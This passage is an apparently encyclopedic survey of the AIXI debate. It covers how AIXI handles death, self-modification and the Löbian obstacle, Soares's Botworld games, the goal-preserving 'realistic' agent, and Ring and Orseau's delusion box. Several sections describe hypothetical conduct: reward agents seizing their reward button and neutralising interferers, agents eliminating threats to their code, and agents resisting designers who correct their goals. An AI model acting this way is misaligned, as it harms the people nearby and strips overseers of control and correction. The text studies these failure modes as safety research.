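The constant percept answers the claim that AIXI has no hypothesis for death, but not the claim that it gives such hypotheses too little weight. Bensinger relied on the second claim when he distinguished errors of ignorance, which every agent with limited data makes, from errors of bias. AIXI is supposed to be an ideal because it makes only errors of ignorance, but he argued that its treatment of death comes from a bias in Solomonoff's weights. He conceded to Cyan, however, that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began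 without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one.

A case from the same discussion suggests how AIXI might arrive at one. Suppose the agent runs on several machines in different cities, which share all their data. When one is destroyed, the agent can no longer perceive or act in that city. After two or three such losses, the simplest rule is that a destroyed machine yields no more percepts. A program that exempts the last remaining machine needs extra bits to encode the exception, so the complexity penalty now favours expecting death.

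Bensinger's reply to a related proposal does not rule out this possibility. His character Rob says that a person sees other people die and draws conclusions about a class that includes himself, whereas AIXI cannot infer anything about its own computation from a twin's. A commenter added that destroying a twin does not end AIXI's own stream of percepts. With the linked machines, however, AIXI's own percepts go blank. The difficulty is greatest for an agent on a single computer that has never suffered partial damage and could be destroyed all at once.

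### Training fear by reward

Xia also proposes to correct AIXI's behaviour without correcting its beliefs. The trainers would lower AIXI's reward slightly whenever it starts to lift the anvil and raise the reward when it moves away from the edge of a volcano, so that it learns to avoid danger without needing to know what death is.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob answers that a robot that rescues mountain climbers cannot just stay away from cliffs. It has to know which movements near the edge would be fatal, and it gets no second attempt. The trainers can also punish AIXI only for approaching dangers they recognise. If AIXI predicts that they will overlook some exotic threat, it has no reason to avoid it.

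He adds that small punishments may not deter an agent that suspects there is a large reward at the foot of the cliff, and that the threatened punishment might have to be about as large as all of AIXI's future reward. This seems too high if the complexity penalty is as he describes. Suppose again that the agent earns 0.5 per cycle with 1,000 cycles left, and that the hidden reward is worth an extra 0.5 per cycle. If the hypothesis that this reward exists takes 10 extra bits to describe, the expected gain from jumping is about 0.49, and a punishment of 1 for going near the edge outweighs it. With a million cycles left, the expected gain is about 488 and the punishment has to be larger than that, but 488 is only about a thousandth of the 500,000 that the agent expects to earn.

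Rob's remaining objection is harder to answer. AIXI sees its trainers' hands move towards the button before each punishment, and it correctly infers that there will be no punishment when the trainers are away. It has learned when people punish it, but it still knows nothing about the drop.

The specialist was more hopeful about training and compared it to raising a child. Adults punish early experiments with anything dangerous, and later teach the child to do some dangerous things safely. AIXI might be easier to raise than a teenager, since it explores only when exploring increases its expected reward. But the specialist admitted that keeping control this way might be very hard over long periods.

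### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a representation of death that AIXI had contained from the start. Some programs in its mixture stop printing percepts, which is why the mixture is only a semimeasure. Martin and colleagues proposed reading the shortfall in its probabilities as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, this is

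$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1-\sum_e \nu(e \mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts $e$. If an environment gives probability 0.6 to one percept, 0.3 to another and nothing to the rest, the probability of death is 0.1.

Xia therefore did not need to add halting programs, because a program that never prints again has the same effect. Wyeth later made this point in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI* and added that such a program could in some cases be the most plausible hypothesis. Bensinger had mentioned these programs in a footnote to *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, but his main argument did not account for them.

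Martin and colleagues then compared describing death as the end of percepts with describing it as a state in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. They proved that every policy has the same value under both descriptions, provided the permanent percept carries a reward of 0. This result supports the specialist's claim that a constant percept can stand in for death, and it specifies the percept's reward, which the specialist had left open.

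Because death has a fixed reward of 0, whether an agent avoids it depends on the sign of the other rewards. Suppose an agent already knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain death. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive expected return, the agent avoids the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, it takes the fatal action at once. For example, if staying alive gives a reward of 0.8 per cycle for three cycles, living is worth 2.4 and death 0, so the agent lives. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, living is worth −0.6 and death is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself.

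Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. Here it does, because the constant isn't added to the implicit reward for death. Designers can avoid the problem by including an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested that the effect could also be useful, since an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself as soon as it was able to, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They noted that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk.

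The agent in these theorems knows the true probability of death. AIXI has to estimate it, and can only do so from histories in which it survived. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 in each cycle, and AIXI compares it with a safe environment that is otherwise identical. The probability of surviving a cycle is 1 in the safe environment and 0.9 in the risky one, so each cycle AIXI survives multiplies the risky environment's weight relative to the safe one by 0.9. If they start with equal weight, the risky environment has only about 0.5 per cent of their combined weight after 50 cycles, even though the true probability of death in each cycle is still 0.1.

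The general theorem is that AIXI's estimated probability of death on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk. A constant high risk rarely produces this false belief, even though the theorem looks like a proof of immortalism. In the example, only about one agent in 200 would survive the 50 cycles. An agent that faces danger less often can live longer and form the same false belief from its good luck.

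The estimate can also remain high for actions the agent has not taken. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. If AIXI believes the cliff is deadly and always takes the safe action, its experience never counts against that belief. They conclude that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Whether AIXI expects the anvil to kill it therefore depends on the weight it gives to death before it has tried anything similar, and the theorems do not determine that weight.

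### Death or ignorance

When Hutter returned to the missing probability nine years later, he no longer assumed that it meant death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is equally natural to read it as ignorance. A program may stop producing output because it is a defective predictor, stuck in a calculation that never finishes. It then makes no prediction about the next percept, and the world may continue as before.

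On this reading, AIXI's beliefs correspond to a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral to evaluate a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation after a silence is zero reward forever. That has the same value as death on the earlier reading, so the agent makes the same choices.

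Their example of a "perilous" environment shows what happens when 0 is not a possible reward. The agent has two actions, which pay 1 and 2. Choosing the second ends the interaction with probability 1/2, before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. An agent that always takes the safe action gets a total of 1. For an agent that always takes the risky one, the chance of receiving the reward in cycle $t$ is also $2^{-t}$, so under the death reading its expected total is

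$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The safe policy is therefore better. Under the ignorance reading, the agent assumes that the lowest possible reward, 1, keeps arriving after a silence. If the silence comes after $n$ percepts, which has probability $2^{-(n+1)}$, the total is $2-2^{-n}$. The average over all $n$ is 4/3, so the risky policy is better under this reading.

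The ignorance reading also removes the effect of shifting the reward scale, because the worst possible reward shifts with all the others. An agent with rewards between −1 and 0 expects −1 per cycle after a silence, so it no longer has a reason to seek silence. But if the silence is death, the agent in the perilous environment expects rewards it will never receive. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Their more general version of AIXI lets designers assign a utility directly to histories that end, so the value of death need not depend on where the reward scale starts.

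The paper also weakens the best technical reply to Bensinger. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program can stop producing output for unrelated reasons, and Solomonoff's weights don't link this to the destruction of a particular computer. The existence of such programs therefore refutes the claim that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its percepts end, but it doesn't ensure that AIXI will expect them to end when the anvil falls.

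AIXI's safety then depends mostly on what it has learned about damaged equipment, and on whether a dead reward wire counts as a low reward. According to Wyeth's comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter thinks an agent will learn enough from watching itself act that the anvil won't matter in practice. This is plausible for an agent with long and varied experience, though nobody has proved it. An agent that encounters an anvil early would have little protection. Humans face that risk too, but they are born with some caution and have parents to protect them. AIXI's definition includes neither safeguard. Hutter has proposed giving mortal robots reflexes and a guarded childhood, which would supply both from outside the formula.

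A constant percept describes only an agent that has stopped completely. If the anvil damages the robot's memory but leaves the processor running, the robot still receives varied percepts and acts on them, but it no longer chooses its actions by AIXI's formula. AIXI would still plan as if every action after the damage would maximise expected reward.

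## Rewriting the agent's own program

An anvil can alter a robot's program by accident. An agent that can write to its own memory could also change its program on purpose, perhaps to run faster or to bind itself to a promise. AIXI's formula does not include this choice. The critics first discussed this question in 2004, in an argument about a different design that chooses its own code.

### The Gödel machine

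*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the environment and a utility function. It looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace the proof searcher too.

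If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. This result assumes that the axioms are consistent. The machine must also forgo any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove.

AIXItl's proof search, by contrast, is a fixed part of its design. Schmidhuber pointed out that a Gödel machine could start with AIXItl as its problem solver and then abandon it. For example, if the axioms describe a lever that always gives a reward, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt AIXItl's long initial search and start pressing the lever.

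In October 2004, on the mailing list where he had challenged AIXItl, Yudkowsky argued that the machine would have trouble replacing its own proof checker, because it would have to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Dai thought this requirement was too strong. He replied that the machine would switch provers for speed, so it would only have to prove that the new prover proves exactly the same theorems as the old one.

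Yudkowsky answered that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If the machine's initial program keeps pressing a button that gives an electric shock, a version that presses twice as fast is worse. The machine therefore needs the premise that its present checker works, which it may be unable to prove. He sketched a repair that separately tests whether a new checker accepts only proofs that the old one would accept. But the machine could then never rewrite the parts that apply this test, which would weaken Schmidhuber's claim that it can modify itself completely.

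Dai saw no need for a separate test. He proposed choosing the axioms so that the only way to prove a new checker useful is to prove that it accepts the same proofs faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this, and said he had never come across a formal system for expected utility. Dai acknowledged that the machine cannot fix a carelessly defined utility function, a problem he called "inherited from AIXI".

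In a later LessWrong discussion, *AI reflection problem*, a commenter argued that Dai's solution does not let the machine justify copying all of itself. The solution requires the machine to assume that its own axioms are consistent when it judges rewrites. The machine could then justify copying its prover, but not copying the decision rule that makes this assumption.

### The Löbian obstacle

The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let $T$ be a consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ stand for the statement that $T$ proves $P$. Löb's theorem is that

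$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". Take a false $P$, such as $0=1$. If $T$ could prove "if $T$ proves that $0=1$, then $0=1$", it would also prove that $0=1$, and it would be inconsistent. So $T$ cannot vouch for all its own proofs in advance, even if every one of them is in fact sound.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved from $T$ that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. The agent can prove that any action the successor takes will have been proved safe from $T$. To conclude that the action is safe, it must infer $P$ from $\Box P$, where $P$ is the statement that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that $T$ already proves safe. The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's possible actions itself, which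 defeats the purpose of leaving those decisions to the successor.

An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms. If $T_1$ consists of $T_0$ plus the assumption that everything $T_0$ proves is true, an agent using $T_1$ can approve a successor using $T_0$. But if an agent starts with ten such assumptions, each added on top of the last, every successor has one fewer, and the sequence has to end after ten successors. Each rewrite would therefore take away some of the reasoning power of an agent that is supposed to improve itself.

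In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) made this "Löbian obstacle" the centre of a research problem at MIRI. A tiling agent approves the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which approves another in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They developed the work at two MIRI workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013. They found technical ways around the obstacle, but wrote that these only partly resolved the underlying puzzles.

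Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that closely resemble Gödel machines and approve a change to themselves only after proving it safe. They expected an advanced AI to modify itself often but usually leave most of its design intact. They showed that, under certain assumptions about the outside world, their agent could justify such minor changes. The 2018 survey *Embedded Agency* later included trust in successors as one of its subproblems.

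Yudkowsky opened the discussion with the logician Alfred Tarski's argument that no consistent language can define its own notion of truth. In 2004, Michael Roy Ames replied that the trouble comes from demanding certainty. He argued that people get by with reasonable doubt and by checking their ideas against the world, and that a designed system could do the same with as little doubt as its makers like. This seems right for a single rewrite, but small doubts add up over many. If each rewrite has an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the probability that the goals survive 100 rewrites is about 37 per cent.

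Goertzel suggested that a system that tolerates contradictions might find improvements that its initial axioms could never justify, though with obvious risks. Yudkowsky agreed that a contradiction should not make an AI believe everything, but he saw no reason why an inconsistent system would tend to prove useful or true things.

Christiano instead tried having a system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, an approach described in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Take the sentence "this system gives this sentence a probability below 30 per cent". A system with perfect knowledge of its own probabilities would contradict itself, because a probability below 30 per cent would make the sentence true and any other probability would make it false. Christiano's system assigns the sentence almost exactly 30 per cent, and gives a 30 per cent chance that this probability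 is just below 30 per cent. The proof showed that a consistent assignment should exist, but gave no way to compute it. The researchers had not yet worked out whether the approach would let an agent trust its successor.

### A trade that requires a rewrite

The Löbian obstacle does not arise for AIXI, because AIXI never considers having a successor. In 2014 Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, used two games to show what problems this omission could cause.

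The Precommitment game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect one another's programs. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth \$1, and Omega, a robot in the next cell, carries cargo worth \$100. After five steps, Rob scores the value of the cargo held by robots in his home cell. Omega will drop its cargo in the third step if it is sure that Rob will drop his at the same time. It cannot simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory. It trades only if they contain a simple program, in a prescribed form, that will drop the cargo on the next turn and do nothing else. To win, Rob has to move to Omega's cell, load this program, drop his cargo, pick up the \$100 cargo and go home.

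Soares wrote a short program that wins. He argued that AIXItl could never win, however large it was and however long it trained, and that neither could AIXI in a world where AIXI could run. AIXItl controls only the output register, through which the robot moves and lifts things. It cannot put Omega's program in the other registers, so Omega never trades. Soares attributed the failure to AIXItl having an output that its output channel does not control, namely its own code. Lack of experience does not explain the failure, since he let the game repeat indefinitely with Rob's memory preserved.

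In the HeatingUp game, Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but he needs a long computation to discover how to exploit it. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, he gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1 whatever Rob does. Neither player reads any code, but a cautious Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if he heats up.

AIXItl runs about $2^l$ programs in every cycle, so it heats up even when it is going to cooperate. It gets 1, while an agent that can pause its calculations gets 2. As in the game against its copy, the other player's move depends on how the agent computes as well as on what it does. AIXItl may learn to predict Omega's defection perfectly, but none of its actions reduces the amount of computation it does.

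### Objections to the games

One commenter pointed out that humans would do no better. A person cannot turn her brain into a fixed list of commands by force of will or stop it from giving off heat. Soares replied that an ideal agent should be able to win the HeatingUp game whether or not humans can. That is a fair standard for an ideal agent, but it differs from the one Yudkowsky set in 2003, when he promised a task that humans could solve and AIXItl could not.

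The same commenter blamed the component that turns AIXItl's output into physical effects. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs one, and Soares had chosen one that cannot reach the registers. Soares had already considered connecting the output to the source code, but he objected that the result would no longer be AIXItl after the first step, so theorems about AIXItl would not apply to it. Another commenter, AlexMennen, expected such an agent to replace itself almost immediately with something useless, because it would begin with no knowledge of what its changes do. He added that any agent without that knowledge would do the same. In his view, Soares's short program wins because its author knew the rules of the game.

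A third commenter proposed wiring that avoids this danger. AIXItl's action in each cycle would be a complete program for the robot. The robot would save a backup of AIXItl, run the program to its end, and then restore AIXItl from the backup. The programs would be in a language in which every program halts and none can touch the backup.

Under this proposal, AIXItl seems able to win the Precommitment game. Omega checks only the first eight registers and allows the program there to run arbitrary code from other registers after the drop, so the backup could be stored in one of those. AIXItl could also win the HeatingUp game, because it does no computing while the robot runs a simple program that cooperates. So the claim that no AIXItl could win holds only for the wiring that Soares chose.

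But the engineer who designs the backup, not AIXItl, has to know that the agent's code is vulnerable. The commenter conceded that AIXItl still would not understand that it might die, would not know that the robot it programs also runs AIXItl, and would have no control over the backup. If Omega insisted on an empty memory, the scheme would need a redesign.

Soares also considered a possible defense of AIXI, that nobody should build it and it should instead serve as a standard outside the world for measuring real agents. He replied that Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, which builds on this idea, also assumes that agents are separate from their environments, so it does not directly apply to physical agents.

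### What the two sides agreed on

Cyan, who had argued that AIXI could learn about anvils, accepted Soares's account of the games. He objected to a stronger claim he thought MIRI was making, that an agent using Solomonoff's way of updating on evidence could never learn such facts. Soares answered, "I make no such claim here." He described his own claims as weak and obvious: that AIXI does not capture everything he wanted from a model of intelligence, and that building a general AI takes more than approximating AIXI ever more closely.

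He also took it to be common ground that a Solomonoff predictor inside the universe, unlike one outside it, has no perfect hypothesis about the universe, but could still be among the best approximations available. His remaining doubt about Solomonoff induction was whether program length gives the right starting weights.

They still disagreed about how AIXItl would treat its own memory. Soares accepted that AIXItl might notice that its memory matches the results of its calculations. But he said it would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting that memory, because it assumes it will go on calculating as AIXItl.

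Cyan eventually conceded the argument to Soares after imagining a program that simulates the whole room, including the robot's processor and its waste heat. The program still receives each action from AIXI and uses it to set the voltage on the simulated output wire. Even if a laser in the simulation cut the robot in half, AIXI's next action would still reach the wire. Cyan became unsure again after rereading an introduction to AIXI.

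He had reason to hesitate, because some programs in AIXI's class, unlike this one, read AIXI's actions for a while and then ignore them.

### Altered hardware as another environment

The anonymous specialist who defended AIXI over the anvil also had a reply about altered hardware. Suppose that after cycle 718, some change to the robot gives action $a_1$ the effect that $a_2$ used to have. AIXI chooses to stretch out its left arm and sees the right arm move. For AIXI this is simply a different environment. If $\nu$ describes the original environment and $f$ is the change, the new environment is

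$$\nu'(e \mid h,a) = \nu(e \mid h, f(a))$$

from cycle 719 onwards. As long as $f$ is computable, $\nu'$ is among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI can learn that the arms have changed places and choose the other action. The specialist said the same of computable changes to the sensors, and added that no computable agent could understand an incomputable change either. AIXI could also learn to upgrade the rest of the robot, while a chip that can already compute AIXI would need no upgrade.

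This covers crossed wires, a jammed arm and a distorted camera image. In each case, the chip still calculates AIXI's action correctly, but something outside the chip interferes with its inputs or outputs. AIXI can therefore observe the effects and adapt.

It does not cover damage to the calculation itself in the same way. Suppose the change installs a simple program that picks the robot's actions from then on. This too can be a computable environment, one that ignores AIXI's actions after the change. V_V, another commenter on Soares's games, argued that AIXI could reason about self-modification this way, as handing the robot over to a successor. But AIXI would have to believe this hypothesis before it made the change, because afterwards there would be no AIXI left to learn from the mistake.

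A small example shows how hard that might be. AIXI earns 0.5 per cycle and has 100 cycles left. A certain action pays a one-off bonus of 5 but installs a program that earns only 0.2 per cycle. The action is really worth $5+20=25$, against 50 for declining it. If AIXI gives weight $w$ to the hypothesis that the new program will take over, and the rest to the hypothesis that it will carry on as before, it values the action at

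$$5 + 50(1-w) + 20w = 55-30w$$

AIXI declines the bonus only if $w$, the weight it gives the takeover hypothesis, is above 1/6. If that hypothesis is 3 bits longer than its rival and fits the past equally well, $w$ is 1/9 and AIXI accepts. Experience with other machines could make the takeover hypothesis the shorter one, as it might in the anvil case, but the specialist gave no argument that it would.

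AlexMennen raised the further difficulty that any successor in these hypotheses is computable, while AIXI is not. AIXI can thus represent being replaced by a simple program, but it has no exact hypothesis for becoming a slightly altered AIXI that is still incomputable. The specialist's defence also does not help with the Precommitment game as Soares set it up, because a hypothesis cannot supply an action that AIXI lacks, only give a new effect to one it has.

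### When an agent would change its goals

Two years after Soares's games, Hutter and three colleagues at the Australian National University built a formal model of self-modification in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). The work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that MIRI supported. Each action in the model combines an ordinary action in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use next.

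"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" gives the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. The paper compares three ways of doing this. A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function but accounts for the fact that the modified policy will choose them.

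For an action $a$ that installs the policy $\pi'$, the realistic agent calculates

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\right]$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the next percept, $u$ is the current utility function, and $V^{\pi'}$ is the expected future utility if the agent then follows $\pi'$. The discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later utility count for less. The ignorant agent uses the same formula with its present policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi'$.

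Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent earns 0.5 per move when it tries to win but would earn 0.1 per move if it no longer cared. It can type the command along with its current move, so the change affects its play only from the next move on.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each type of agent. The hedonistic agent can always act optimally by setting its utility to 1 forever, and it may then care only about surviving. The ignorant agent is indifferent between all changes to itself, so it may make a disastrous one by accident. If the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches.

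Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. An ignorant agent with that rule would also not modify itself. The newer theorem holds even if the realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily. The designers therefore don't need to penalize self-modification, and the agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

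Everitt and colleagues write that agents with a dualistic world view, in which actions can never affect the agent itself, are "typically ignorant". This describes AIXI, because its formula takes a maximum over each future action. AIXI has no incentive to rewrite itself, but it also has no reason to avoid an action that would do so. Hutter co-authored the paper, and so endorsed much the same diagnosis as the critics.

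The realistic agent relies on two strong assumptions to avoid this fault. It knows in advance what each modification will do, and it can compute the expected utility of any policy it might install. The first assumption leaves open how an agent could learn what a modification does without trying it, which Everitt and colleagues named as an important next step. The second avoids the Löbian obstacle without solving it, since the agent never has to trust a successor's proofs.

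A realistic agent protects its original goal even when that goal is wrong. It will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. Dai saw a similar drawback in the Gödel machine. If its designers make the agent explore in ways that lower its expected utility, it may rewrite itself to stop exploring. The theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, and the model leaves out changes made by anyone or anything else.

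## Delusion boxes and agents computed by their environment, 2011 to 2012

In August 2011, five years before that theorem, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring presented two papers on variants of AIXI at a conference on artificial general intelligence. Orseau taught at AgroParisTech in Paris, and Ring worked at IDSIA, a Swiss institute for artificial intelligence. The first paper let the environment read the agent's code. The second, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the agent control its own percepts, and then let the environment overwrite the agent's code.

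They gave the same reason as the critics, that the usual model places agents "outside" the environment, and called this assumption strong and unrealistic. So the objection had appeared in the universal-AI literature almost three years before Bensinger and Soares posted their versions of it. Orseau soon wrote papers with Hutter as well.

### A device for rewriting percepts

The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. In each cycle, the agent sends out an ordinary action together with a program $d_t$ for the box. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

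$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the delusion box passes the agent's inputs on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it. A cleaning robot could program the box to show a spotless floor, or to report full reward whatever the floor looks like. The box represents any way a real agent might interfere with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. All four plan as AIXI does, but they value different things.

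A reward-seeking agent like AIXI sets its reward to 1, the maximum. It has to be fairly confident that the box exists, because trying to use it takes time away from ordinary work. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from working. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per cycle. Working is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

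$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If work gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle, the threshold is 2/3. It rises to about 0.91 if the reward is 0.9. A higher reward for work delays the switch but prevents it only if the agent already receives the maximum.

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility when it observes that the goal has been reached, and each step of delay halves the value. If the box could display the right observations in 3 steps and the real work would take 10, the agent would prefer the box whenever $P$, the probability that the box exists, exceeded $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. It would therefore try the box even if it were 99 per cent sure that there wasn't one.

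The third agent earns utility by predicting its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict, which hides the complicated world from the agent.

Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, has no lasting use for the box. It seeks observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and the box can't supply these because the agent wrote the program and knows what will come out. Orseau said in an interview with MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that an agent can fake a reward by manipulating its surroundings, but it already knows anything it puts there itself.

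The case for the knowledge-seeker is weaker than the case against the other three agents. Ring and Orseau supported their "statements" with "arguments" and gave proofs only where they could. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows how its environment will respond, and they expected the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau conceded to Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he accepted could count as self-delusion. At the time, he was finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on a version without this fault.

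Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent avoids the delusion box because its utility function values learning, but that function gives it no reason to do a task that somebody wants done. It would investigate a dirty floor, for example, but have no reason to clean it.

### An agent with a reward to protect

In the second part of the paper, the environment can overwrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. A reward-seeker that has set its box to 1 can then lose its reward only by losing its code. Ring and Orseau considered a case in which the only alternative to the agent's code is a "simpleton" program that sets the box to 0 forever. The agent then receives 1 exactly as long as its original code is intact. An agent that aims only to preserve its code has the same utility function, so both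 agents have the same best policy.

The reward-seeker can falsify its reward and still see the rest of the world, including any threat to its code. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their whole observation, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau thought that a goal-seeker might therefore look for a safe state before using the box, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

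Bensinger's character Rob predicts much the same behaviour in *The Problem with AIXI*. He says that once AIXI has learned about the people who press its reward button, its best policy is to seize the button and neutralise anyone who might interfere. Bensinger called the underlying trait "preference solipsism", meaning that the agent ultimately values only states of its own inputs.

Critics of AIXI had made the argument informally before Ring and Orseau. Dai warned in 2002 that AIXI would obtain its reward without doing the work, and *Delusion Box*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, credits Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would take control of its reward channel. Ring and Orseau added a formal setting in which to compare AIXI with other agents. Little dispute remained about the behaviour itself, and the anonymous specialist who defended AIXI against the anvil objection agreed that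 it might learn to hack its reward signal, as humans do with drugs.

Seizing the reward, unlike dropping the anvil, is not a mistake by AIXI's own standard. It also has less to do with the Cartesian boundary than it may seem. In the first part of the paper, the knowledge-seeker has the same protected computation as AIXI, yet it leaves the box alone. An agent that fully understood that it was a physical machine could still want only a high number in its reward register. Bensinger himself noted that an agent can be Cartesian without seizing its reward, or the reverse. Removing the boundary would therefore not eliminate preference solipsism.

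Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions, which apply to the agent's model of the world instead of its percepts. A robot that wants the floor to be clean in its model gains nothing by showing itself a picture of a clean floor, because its model still contains the dirty floor behind the picture. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but he points out that agents with inaccurate models will fail in simpler ways first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself while trying to dry her hair.

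A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* made a stronger case for this change. He argued that a utility function restricted to a sensory channel is either wrong or has a second learning system hidden inside it to reconstruct the world from the percepts. Another commenter asked how a utility function could refer to the world when the agent has only its perceptions. Hibbard's pistol example does not answer that question, because even an accurate model may not have a part labelled "floor", and the designers still have to specify which part they mean. Researchers later described this as the problem of finding stable pointers to value.

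### Letting the environment compute the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring described the separation of agent and environment as "reminiscent of dualism in the theory of mind". They wrote that this separation had been a successful working hypothesis but can cause trouble in the real world. An agent that does not recognise that something outside it might alter its memory or its computer may tend towards very risky behaviour.

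Orseau told Muehlhauser that this point was obvious, especially to people who work with robots, but that as far as he knew nobody had formalised it in this way before. He also thought the older framework was quite safe as long as one can treat the robot's skull and brain as unbreakable and unaffected by heat, ageing or drugs.

Orseau and Ring removed the boundary in stages, starting from two existing definitions of a good agent. Legg's measure of intelligence scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. AIXI has the highest score, but the measure ignores how much computation an agent needs, and a machine built to maximise it would calculate forever without acting. In 1995 the computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed *bounded optimality*, the search for the best program that a particular machine can run. If the program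 takes too long, the machine performs a default action. Orseau and Ring combined the two into a search for the best program within fixed limits on memory and time, and let the program choose its successor at each step.

Orseau and Ring then moved the program's code and memory into the environment. The agent only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. This may be the proposed program, a damaged copy, or an upgrade written by humans. Since the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, including what a camera would have recorded, the model no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations. They call this *space embedding*.

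After this step, no reward-seeker can do at least as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives a reward of 0 to an agent with its code and 1 to every other agent. A companion paper on memory departed from AIXI in another way, since AIXI's actions are deterministic. Orseau told Muehlhauser that deterministic behaviour is not always optimal if the environment can alter the agent's memory. For example, if something keeps resetting the memory to the same state, a deterministic agent will keep repeating the same action, while one that acts at random may eventually do something else and escape.

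A space-embedded agent still has an imaginary computer outside the world that runs its code instantly and without using any resources. In the last stage, *space-time embedding*, the environment runs the code instead. Hutter's model uses two Turing machines that cannot access each other's work tapes, while Orseau and Ring's uses a single machine, and the agent is whatever is written on one of its work tapes. Orseau and Ring no longer need a time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

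The resulting definition of the best agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

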